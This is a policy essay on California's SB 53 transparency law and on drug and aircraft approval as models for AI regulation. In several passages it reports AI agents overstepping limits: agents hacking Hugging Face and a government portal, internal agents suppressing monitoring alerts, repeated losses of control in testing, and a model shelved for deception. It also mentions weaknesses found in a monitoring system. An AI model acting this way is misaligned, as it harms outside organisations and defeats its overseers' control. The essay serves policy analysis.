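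Even with expert readers, disclosure may not work. Shen and colleagues, who study disclosure of training data, identify three ways a transparency law can fail. It may not require the information its purpose calls for, nobody may check that the information is accurate, and accurate information may not change what companies do. SB 53 could fail in all three ways. It aims to prevent catastrophes but lets each company choose its tests, it provides for no routine outside check, and an alarming result has no automatic consequence.

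### What carries over to rare catastrophes

| | Restaurant grades | Toxics Release Inventory | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A letter | An amount of each chemical | A safety plan and summaries of risk assessments |
| Who does the measuring | A public inspector | The company | The company, with outside help if it chooses |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the customer | Mostly the neighbours | Possibly millions of strangers |
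| How often the harm happens | All the time | All the time | Very rarely, if ever |

The inventory suggests that companies may respond to publication even when the people harmed are not their customers. But a journalist can use its figures to rank factories or to compare a factory's record with the previous year's. Frontier developers' disclosures may be harder to compare, because two developers may define danger differently, run different tests and describe the results in words instead of numbers.

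The rarity of catastrophes also makes a disclosure law hard to evaluate. Suppose a country faces a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a disclosure law halves it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 20 years is about 82 percent without the law and 90 percent with it. Because the country would probably avoid one either way, 20 years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether the law worked.

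Smaller failures are easier to count. OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If every developer reported such a count annually, using a common definition, that would be the closest AI equivalent to reporting the amount of a chemical released. SB 53 doesn't require this, and Bonta's office obtained OpenAI's figure through its dealings with the company.

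### What companies publish when they have a choice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much AI companies disclosed before SB 53 took effect. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators covering how they build their main model, what the model can do and how people use it. They asked the companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI.

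The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

These years are not strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it did not. The earlier rise was partly a response to the index, since the companies in the 2024 edition published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators when the researchers asked for it. Voluntary disclosure can evidently grow quickly under outside pressure and shrink again within a year, which is a good argument for a legal minimum.

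The index is a poor measure of safety, though. Many of its indicators concern training data, labour, energy and economic effects, so a company could gain 20 points without revealing anything about biological weapons. The findings on evaluations are more relevant here. Companies published many results but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions can look more capable than it is, which makes the published scores harder to interpret.

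Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI. The law got the second-highest of four ratings, "partial", for security, transparency and cooperation. It was rated "vague" on five principles, including safety and accountability, and "absent" on data stewardship and explainability. The analysis concludes that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions, whereas the principles require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, and that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles. The analysis is a useful list of what the legislature left out, but it is not evidence about how companies have behaved under the law. A statute about catastrophes should perhaps also not be rated lower for ignoring intellectual property in training data.

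### Did OpenAI break its own plan?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as having "High" cyber capability. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

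OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had worked on SB 1047 and was now at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and thought they weren't ambiguous.

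Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was inconclusive. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, especially since an earlier, weaker model had topped a benchmark for completing tasks independently. As with the hypothetical virology company, the answer depends on whether the framework required safeguards until OpenAI had ruled out the ability or only once OpenAI had found it. OpenAI wrote the framework and, in practice, chose the interpretation that allowed the release.

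The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or court finding on the allegation appears to have followed by December 2026. Publication partly worked, because a small outside group could compare OpenAI's plan with its report on the model and identify a specific discrepancy within days. It is still unknown whether the penalty for breaking a plan has any force.

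SB 53 has affected how companies organise their promises. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025 and described its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Such a split may be administratively convenient, but it makes the voluntary promises harder to enforce.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

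SB 53 probably did not apply to this change, because the pledge was in the voluntary policy. If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have dropped it, but would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law was also not the reason the public found out, because Anthropic had been publishing its policy, with each revision, since 2023.

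Because the change was public, critics could see exactly what the company had withdrawn. They objected, but the company did not restore the pledge. A legal duty to publish would have added little here. A rule requiring state approval before a company weakens its safety plan might have preserved the pledge, but it would also give companies a strong reason never to make one.

### The attacks OpenAI did not notice

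OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI announced the incident the next day, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

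SB 53 did not require any of this disclosure. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the hack, in which nobody died or was injured. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. But wider coverage alone would not have brought the news out sooner, because OpenAI went public on July 21, before either state's deadline. Counting from a discovery date of July 20, New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on July 23 and California's 15-day limit on August 4.

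The longer delay came before the discovery. A duty to report an incident once the company knows about it gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report, and may even reward it for not looking. An earlier intrusion shows the same problem. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Bonta's complaint lists foreign government health databases among the targets that OpenAI and others identified only after the Hugging Face attack. If the portal was one of these databases, the intrusion went unrecognised for at least 11 days, and possibly much longer. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News around the start of October that the company had notified affected organisations, but did not say when it had done so.

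OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would address the delay in discovering incidents, which a shorter reporting deadline would not. Lawmakers did learn from the incident, but their information came from a victim's announcement and OpenAI's voluntary reports, not from the law's reporting channel.

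Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that his two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and the complaint's caption cites those laws, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control, and that it failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI says the case singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

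The lawsuit shows how published statements can become evidence. Bonta cites OpenAI's safety promises and its October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. If companies see their candid reports used against them, they may publish fewer. A mandate reduces that problem for the information it covers, because companies are no longer free to withhold it.

The fines in this case may be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control once each against the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. Daniel Ho, who worked on the restaurant study, told Myrow that the larger benefits could be a court order to improve monitoring and a fuller account of what happened, obtained through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.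 Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI denies stonewalling. After months of investigation under existing powers, the state was still not satisfied that it knew about every incident.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October is the best example of a company holding back a model it considered unsafe. The company said it did so because of the deception and overreach it had seen in its own tests. No disclosure law gave an official the power to stop the release. SB 53 could have made the release unlawful if OpenAI's framework barred releasing such a model, but the company did not give that as its reason.

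Outside pressure may still have contributed. By the time the news came out on September 28, Bonta had opened a formal investigation, and he issued a subpoena that week. After the Hugging Face attack, another incident would also have hurt OpenAI's reputation far more. Nobody outside the company can separate these influences from the effect of the test results, so although disclosure accompanied a cautious decision, there is no good evidence that it caused the decision.

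OpenAI also didn't have to publish a transparency report on the shelved model, because SB 53 requires one only when a company releases a model. Researchers could probably learn more about deception from a model that failed its tests than from several that passed. A better rule might require a short report whenever a developer abandons a planned release for safety reasons, though it would have to avoid punishing the developer for being careful.

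### Trade secrets, security and internal use

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information private, since details of a training method can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that in December 2025 xAI sued over a California law other than SB 53, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 largely avoids this conflict by allowing redactions, but each redaction makes the remaining claims harder for outsiders to check.

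Some safety findings would be dangerous to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing details of the weaknesses before Anthropic fixed them would have helped an attacker and might have helped a misbehaving model evade the monitoring.

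Both problems are worst for models that companies use internally, including to build newer models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models, and OpenAI had left out or removed some of the safeguards it puts in its public products, according to Bonta's complaint. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. A quarterly summary could therefore meet California's requirement without giving officials much idea of what the models were doing.

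They propose questions with more definite answers. A developer might report whether its models usually work for minutes, hours or days without human direction, and what proportion of changes to its training system a human expert reviews. It might also report whether it has tried to make its models fool the software that monitors them. If a developer said that human experts reviewed 90 percent of changes to its training system in one quarter and 40 percent in the next, an official would know to ask about the drop.

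Publishing even these figures could do harm. A company that announced it was moving most of its computing power to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend short public summaries, with fuller confidential reports for regulators and trusted outside experts. This is a sensible compromise, and they cite research suggesting that people do better work when they expect an audit. But customers, journalists and groups like the Midas Project can't respond to a report they never see. Pressure would have to come from the officials and experts who do, and under SB 53 the state office that receives the summaries cannot order extra tests.

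## How far does the comparison with drug approval hold?

American drug law began with disclosure. The federal government started regulating the labels on medicines in 1906. In 1938 it began to require evidence that a new drug was safe, and from 1962 it also required evidence that the drug worked. People who want "an FDA for AI", modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, usually have the 1962 system in mind. That system depends on being able to answer most of the important questions about a drug through trials before it goes on sale. Nobody has an equivalent trial for a frontier model, so the comparison is more useful for arguing that developers should prove safety than for working out how they could do it.

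### From labels to proof

The AI Now Institute's report *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) explains that the 1906 law required manufacturers to say on the label if a drug departed from a standard form. Officials could inspect and remove drugs already on sale, but companies could launch a drug without permission.

Then a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to apply to the FDA with evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The agency had at most 180 days to refuse, according to Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). If it hadn't decided by then, the company could start selling the drug.

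Congress closed that gap in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 about expensive new drugs that did little good, but his bill probably passed because of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 rules, although some doctors had received it for loosely regulated experiments. The new law required proof of effectiveness as well as safety and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people. It also removed the deadline, so a drug could not go on the market before the FDA finished reviewing it.

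Drug regulation continued to require disclosure after it began requiring proof of safety. A 2007 law required the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals and companies to release some of their own data.

Drug regulation took decades to require proof, which may encourage supporters of the transparency laws. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that review before sale depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials. A legislature in 1906 could not have required evidence that nobody yet knew how to produce. But Congress required proof of safety only after a mass poisoning. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this weakness in gradual regulation, since the most severe AI risks could leave society in a position that is hard to escape.

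### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a molecule on animals, then registers it with the FDA and submits a plan for human trials, which the agency can change or stop. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy people. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease.

The company and the agency agree in advance on endpoints, the outcomes that will show whether the drug works. Survival is the obvious one for a cancer drug, but it can take years to measure, so the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint such as a shrinking tumour. The company then submits a huge file of results and manufacturing data, and the agency weighs benefits against risks. A side effect that would keep a headache pill off the market may be tolerable in a drug for a fatal cancer. If the trials don't show that the drug works, the company can't sell it.

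Regulators approve a drug for stated uses, and the company may advertise only the effects it has demonstrated. Doctors can still prescribe the drug for other conditions, which is called off-label use.

After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects and searches health records for signs of harm. It can demand new warnings or further trials, and can take the drug off the market. But its influence over the company drops once the drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later they had completed 26. AI Now concludes that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, which is a reason to doubt that suspension powers could fully replace approval.

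### Two ways to be wrong

A drug regulator can approve a harmful drug or hold back a good one. Raising the standard of proof makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Extra trials can reduce both errors, but patients have to wait for the results.

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, but there is a 5 percent chance that it has a hidden defect and would instead save nobody and kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed. Another trial would certainly find the defect but would take two years. The delay would lead to 1,900 deaths on average (95 percent of 2,000) and prevent 500, so the trial isn't worth running. If the defect would kill 100,000 people instead, the trial would prevent 5,000 deaths on average and would easily be worth running. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how much harm the product could do before someone withdrew it.

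The harm from approving a bad drug is also easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. Newspapers printed photographs of children whom thalidomide had injured, but it is hard to identify the patients who died because a good drug came two years late. Critics of the FDA argue that this difference makes its officials too cautious.

### Peltzman and the drug lag

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the first serious attempt to measure the cost of that caution. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs containing a formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

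Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the 1962 law by fitting a model to figures for 1948 to 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. For the years after the law, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the entire fall in new drugs to the law.

Losing those drugs would not matter much if most of them were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a typical new drug should have dropped after a few years of experience, but it barely did. He estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year from missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition. The savings on ineffective drugs looked trivial. Even a harsh reading of the American Medical Association's drug evaluations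 implied savings of only $100 million to $150 million a year, an estimate he thought he should cut by more than half. He concluded that the law's overall effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

The fall in new drugs is the better supported half of this result. The model rests on only 15 years of data, and thalidomide might have made companies more cautious without any new law. But Peltzman also cited figures from William Wardell's study of the "drug lag" between the United States and other countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage of discoveries probably doesn't explain that relative decline, because it should have affected Britain too.

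Peltzman's estimate of the drugs' value is less secure because it relies on doctors and patients learning from experience which drugs work. Many patients get better on their own and credit the drug, which is why researchers run controlled trials. The libertarian magazine Reason, which admired the study, expected defenders of the law to attack this trust in consumers' judgement. Peltzman also checked his result against expert opinion. Using the association's evaluations, he placed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 in a deliberately broad "not effective" group, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. He considered this evidence of improvement too weak to rely on, but it does not show that the law made no difference.

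Later critics of the FDA have extended the argument. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy text, also compares approved uses with off-label ones and concludes that the agency does more harm than good. The comparison is a little unfair, because a drug prescribed off-label has already passed safety trials for another use. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. This is strong evidence that delay can do great harm, but it isn't evidence against requiring proof, because the manufacturers still ran large randomised trials first.

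David Seidman, a political scientist who examined the early studies, wrote that policymakers received them very coldly. He also thought the balance was hard to assess because it depends on values as well as uncertain facts.

The most important limit on applying Peltzman's study to AI is that he measured the cost of requiring proof of effectiveness. Proposals such as *Affirmative safety* resemble the 1938 requirement to prove safety, which was already in force throughout the years he compared, so his comparison did not measure its effect. He left the effectiveness requirement's impact on drug safety to a longer study, and said that including it made the overall loss larger.

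### What approval adds to testing

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The definition excludes New York's filing rule and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, which would require AI systems to be tested but not to pass the tests.

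Carpenter's earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), applied the idea only to putting a product on the market. The joint version could also cover a training run.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's power to refuse approval changes what companies do long before the regulator uses it. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company runs more experiments and follows the prescribed methods more closely. Most of the cost of approval, and most of its benefit, comes from those experiments rather than from the final decision. AI Now draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

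Repeated dealings with the regulator strengthen the incentive. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a rich company needs the regulator to trust its next application. The same would probably be true of frontier developers, whose models can become outdated within months.

Approval might also help companies by giving customers a reason to trust products they can't judge for themselves. Peltzman considered this possibility, noting that buyers would be sceptical of an evaluator paid by a drug company. If the FDA's endorsement had supplied that trust, demand for new drugs should have risen after 1962, but he found that it fell. His data don't rule out a benefit that took longer to appear.

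### Testing the comparison on four points

Drug approval works as well as it does because of four features of drugs. Airliners share most of these features, but frontier models have them only in part.

| Feature | New drug | Airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Treating named conditions | Flying within set limits | Almost any task with text or software |
| Measurable endpoint | Survival, tumour size, known side effects | Known ways for parts and systems to fail | Partial tests, but no agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
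| Stable product | The same molecule in every pill | A fixed design, with review of changes | Developers update it, and customers retrain it or add tools |
| Harm confined to users | Mostly the patient | Mostly passengers and crew | Possibly millions of people who never used it |

A drug trial tests a defined use, such as lowering blood pressure, but no trial can cover everything people might do with a general-purpose model. AI Now therefore thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications, and suggests that financial regulators' treatment of systemic risk may be a better guide for the general-purpose models beneath them. It also wants developers to demonstrate benefits, because risks can't be weighed against benefits that haven't been measured. The FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test would face this problem.

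The objection is weaker if the regulator assesses only catastrophic risk. To assess whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, a regulator wouldn't need to study how well it writes contracts. The FDA doesn't control every use of a drug either, since doctors can prescribe drugs off-label.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the difficulty of finding a measurable endpoint perhaps the biggest obstacle to applying the drug approval model to AI. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, have standard ways to measure it, and can expect to see enough cases in a large trial to estimate its frequency. AI regulators may face what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and their list may not even be complete. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough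 fall in house prices, and red teams can likewise miss harms they don't think to test for.

The 2025 biology trial used harmless laboratory tasks as a surrogate endpoint for making a virus. Nobody can check whether success at those tasks predicts a pandemic, because no AI-assisted pandemic has happened and nobody would run the experiment. Cancer researchers, by contrast, can check over time whether patients whose tumours shrink also live longer.

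Carpenter and Ezell also warn against regulating too strictly. Someone can always imagine a way the world might end, so a regulator that imposed its strictest rule for every imagined disaster would block everything. A regulator should consider how people would respond if things started to go wrong.

Drug approval relies on a stable product. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Customers can alter an AI model after it is tested, so a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs a new review. That is manageable if the model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can freeze a version and record each change, but close to impossible for an open-weight model.

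An unreleased model is also more dangerous than an unapproved drug. Hardly anyone tries to steal failed drugs, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it at once. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or for the data centres that host them.

A drug's harms fall mainly on the patients who take it, and they accept the risk in the hope of a benefit, usually on a doctor's advice. If the drug proves dangerous, the injuries occur one patient at a time, and the regulator can withdraw it before most people have taken it. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would harm people who had never accepted the risk, and withdrawing the model would not stop the epidemic. Such risks also cross borders, so a strict approval law in one country gives limited protection if developers can work somewhere with weaker rules.

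The first three differences make it harder to produce convincing evidence of safety before release. The spread of harm, however, strengthens the case for approval, because it makes releasing a model without that evidence more dangerous. A legislature that rejected approval because AI isn't like a drug would be right that testing is difficult, but it would still need to provide some protection against harms that a recall can't undo.

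### When approval could work for AI

Carpenter and Ezell think approval is possible for frontier AI, but that the conditions for it may not exist yet. They would want agreed tests for a manageable set of risks, and a regulator able to confirm that developers ran the tests properly. Drug companies find it hard to hide a trial because hospitals, universities, statisticians and funders all take part, but an AI company can test a model in private and leave an unfavorable result out of its report.

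The regulator must also know who is developing what. This would be easier if there were only a few large developers, and the companies that rent out computing power could report unusually large training runs. If cheaper methods let hundreds of small laboratories build dangerous models, an approval system might cover only the developers that volunteered for it. Drug regulators get help from doctors, who control prescriptions, and from insurers, who can refuse to pay for a drug. AI Now points out that no comparable group stands between an AI company and its customers.

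Carpenter and Ezell expect lighter rules to build some of these conditions. Regulators learn how to define a model through registration, and which failures to test for through incident reports. Some of this learning has begun under the laws in California and the EU. Looser rules in other countries need not lower standards, since European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation and later moved towards it. But the FDA's powers took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell wrote before the Hugging Face attack showed that a developer could fail to notice what its own agents were doing.

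### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as its main model for regulation. Like his later proposals in November, the plan would require outside tests and let the government block releases. It would also let the government reverse them. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei was much less enthusiastic about the FDA's approval process for medicines, which typically takes seven to eight years, and wanted faster approval for the new drugs that AI may help discover.

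The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts this plan with one that OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release.

Aviation is in one respect a better comparison than medicine, because aircraft manufacturers combine tests with analysis of how each part could fail, much as a safety case would. They need the analysis because regulators can't crash thousands of airliners to see how often they fail. But engineers understand wings and engines far better than anyone understands a frontier model, and they have learned from a century of accident investigations.

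The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay also puts less of the burden on the developer than the FAA does. Under one of its options, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. A suggested limit on the agency would stop it from acting on its own view of the risk. Suppose a well-qualified evaluator examined the virology company's model and reported that nobody could tell whether it was dangerous. The company could probably release the model because the evaluator would not have found a significant risk, whereas an aircraft manufacturer that could not show its design was safe would not get a certificate.

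Even a real certificate is only as reliable as the review behind it. The FAA lets authorised employees of a manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf, as it did for Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. It made MCAS more powerful during development without ensuring that key FAA officials understood the change, and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

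The FAA had treated the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it first certified in 1967. An AI developer would have the same incentive to describe a much more capable model as an update to an approved one. The FAA also let the MAX keep flying after the first crash and grounded it only after the second, when many other countries had already done so. Once a product is approved, the burden of proof can shift in practice to those who think it is unsafe.

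Anthropic's framework would avoid the most obvious flaw in the Boeing arrangement by barring evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. It also suggests paying them from a common fund and assigning highly rated evaluators at random, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and could question the developer about its models and safeguards. This access should make it harder to hide a change like the one to MCAS, but an evaluator who relies on the developer's reports can still miss a danger the developer hasn't noticed.

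## Would a proof requirement cost too much innovation?

Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe could hold back innovation by delaying useful models, imposing fixed costs that start-ups struggle to pay, and discouraging developers from releasing model weights. It could also help foreign competitors catch up. Published estimates of compliance costs are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but they cover paperwork, not delay. Delay is probably the larger burden, and nobody appears to have measured it for AI.

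### When is a month's delay worth it?

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made an early case against licensing in R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (June 2023). Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, they wrote, so many formal assessments would be obsolete before they were finished. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a sequel in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that holding back a frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy, from medical diagnosis to cyber defence. It responded to Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, who had said the Trump administration might release advanced models only after they were "proven safe".

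The sequel contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model often lasts. That exaggerates the likely delay, because the drug figure includes discovery and other work that a company would do even without a regulator. Approval can also be much faster. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) reports that the tests that led to the 737 MAX's authorisation took less than two years. But a three-month review would still take up a quarter of the useful life of a model that is out of date after a year.

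Suppose a month of extra testing would cost society $10 billion in lost benefits, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the testing would halve the probability of a catastrophe. If that probability is 4 percent without testing, testing prevents an expected loss of $20 billion and is worth the delay. If it is 1 percent, testing prevents an expected loss of only $5 billion, so the delay isn't worth it. The break-even probability is 2 percent, or in general *D* / (*r* × *H*), where *D* is the cost of the delay, *r* is the share of the risk that testing removes, and *H* is the harm.

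| Change to the example | Testing pays if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2 percent |
| The delay lasts six months | 12 percent |
| Testing removes only a tenth of the risk | 10 percent |
| The catastrophe would cost $10 trillion | 0.2 percent |
| Officials or the developer can stop 90 percent of the harm after release | 20 percent |
| A foreign model would cause 80 percent of the harm anyway | 10 percent |

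The third row matters most to academic critics who doubt that licensing is feasible. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn that lawyers propose rules that may be technically impossible, while computer scientists propose solutions that may be infeasible or illegal. If the available tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, waiting for their results achieves little. But they also examine disclosure, registration and auditing, so they do not simply favour disclosure over licensing.

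The answer also depends heavily on whether someone can catch and reverse the harm after release. A developer that hosts its own model might notice that criminals are using it for fraud, cut them off and compensate the victims. If monitoring reduced the damage to a tenth of what it would otherwise be, releasing the model and watching it would usually be better. Nobody could reverse an epidemic, so the 2 percent figure would still apply there. Monitoring may also fail, as it did in the Hugging Face attack.

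The arithmetic is awkward for supporters of very strict limits. For a model already at the 1 in 100,000 limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested, halving the remaining risk would be worth $5 million, enough to justify about 20 minutes of delay. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, halving the risk would justify about 36 hours. To defend a longer delay, supporters would have to argue that the harm would be even greater or that delay costs much less than $10 billion a month.

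Delay may well cost less than that. Customers can use the previous model or a competitor's in the meantime, so they lose only the improvement. The delays also don't necessarily add up. If the developer trains its next model while officials review the current one, each model arrives only a month later than it would have without the rule. A rule covering training or internal use could cost much more, because developers use their models to build new ones and each delay could push back all later models.

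Like the Hand formula, this calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If experts put the virology company's risk between 0.1 and 5 percent, a month of testing is worth between $500 million and $25 billion.

### The developers' own pauses

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it still released GPT-6 Astra in September. A leading developer can therefore survive weeks of delay in a very competitive market, which is evidence against the claim that any delay would be ruinous.

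The pauses don't show that delay does little harm. OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and it kept smaller runs going. It also had specific reasons to worry, which made waiting unusually valuable, whereas an approval rule would delay harmless models too. A start-up with only one product might not have survived the same wait.

A voluntary pause also has different effects from a legal one. When one company pauses, its customers can switch to a competitor, so the company bears much of the loss. If the law made every company wait, none would lose ground to the others, but customers would have nowhere else to go. The three-week suspension of Anthropic's models in June falls between the two, because the government imposed it on a single company.

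### Compliance costs for small companies

Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at a16z, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules and start-ups can't. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, his colleague Guido Appenzeller describes companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. He says writing an impact report would slow such a team down substantially.

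The available cost figures are all predictions. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters. It estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that quarterly reports were too burdensome and asked for one or two a year.

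Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute compared the official figure with others in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He asked three AI models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take. He then used a similar method for New York's RAISE bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites predicted costs of bringing some systems into line with the EU AI Act.

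| Rule | Predicted burden on each company | Who made the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule | 333 hours a year | Commerce Department |
| The same rule | 280, 380 or 1,140 hours in the first year | Three AI models |
| The same rule | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | The head of a payments company |
| RAISE bill, June 2025 | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Several AI models |
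| EU AI Act | Up to €400,000 for some systems | Studies cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy* |

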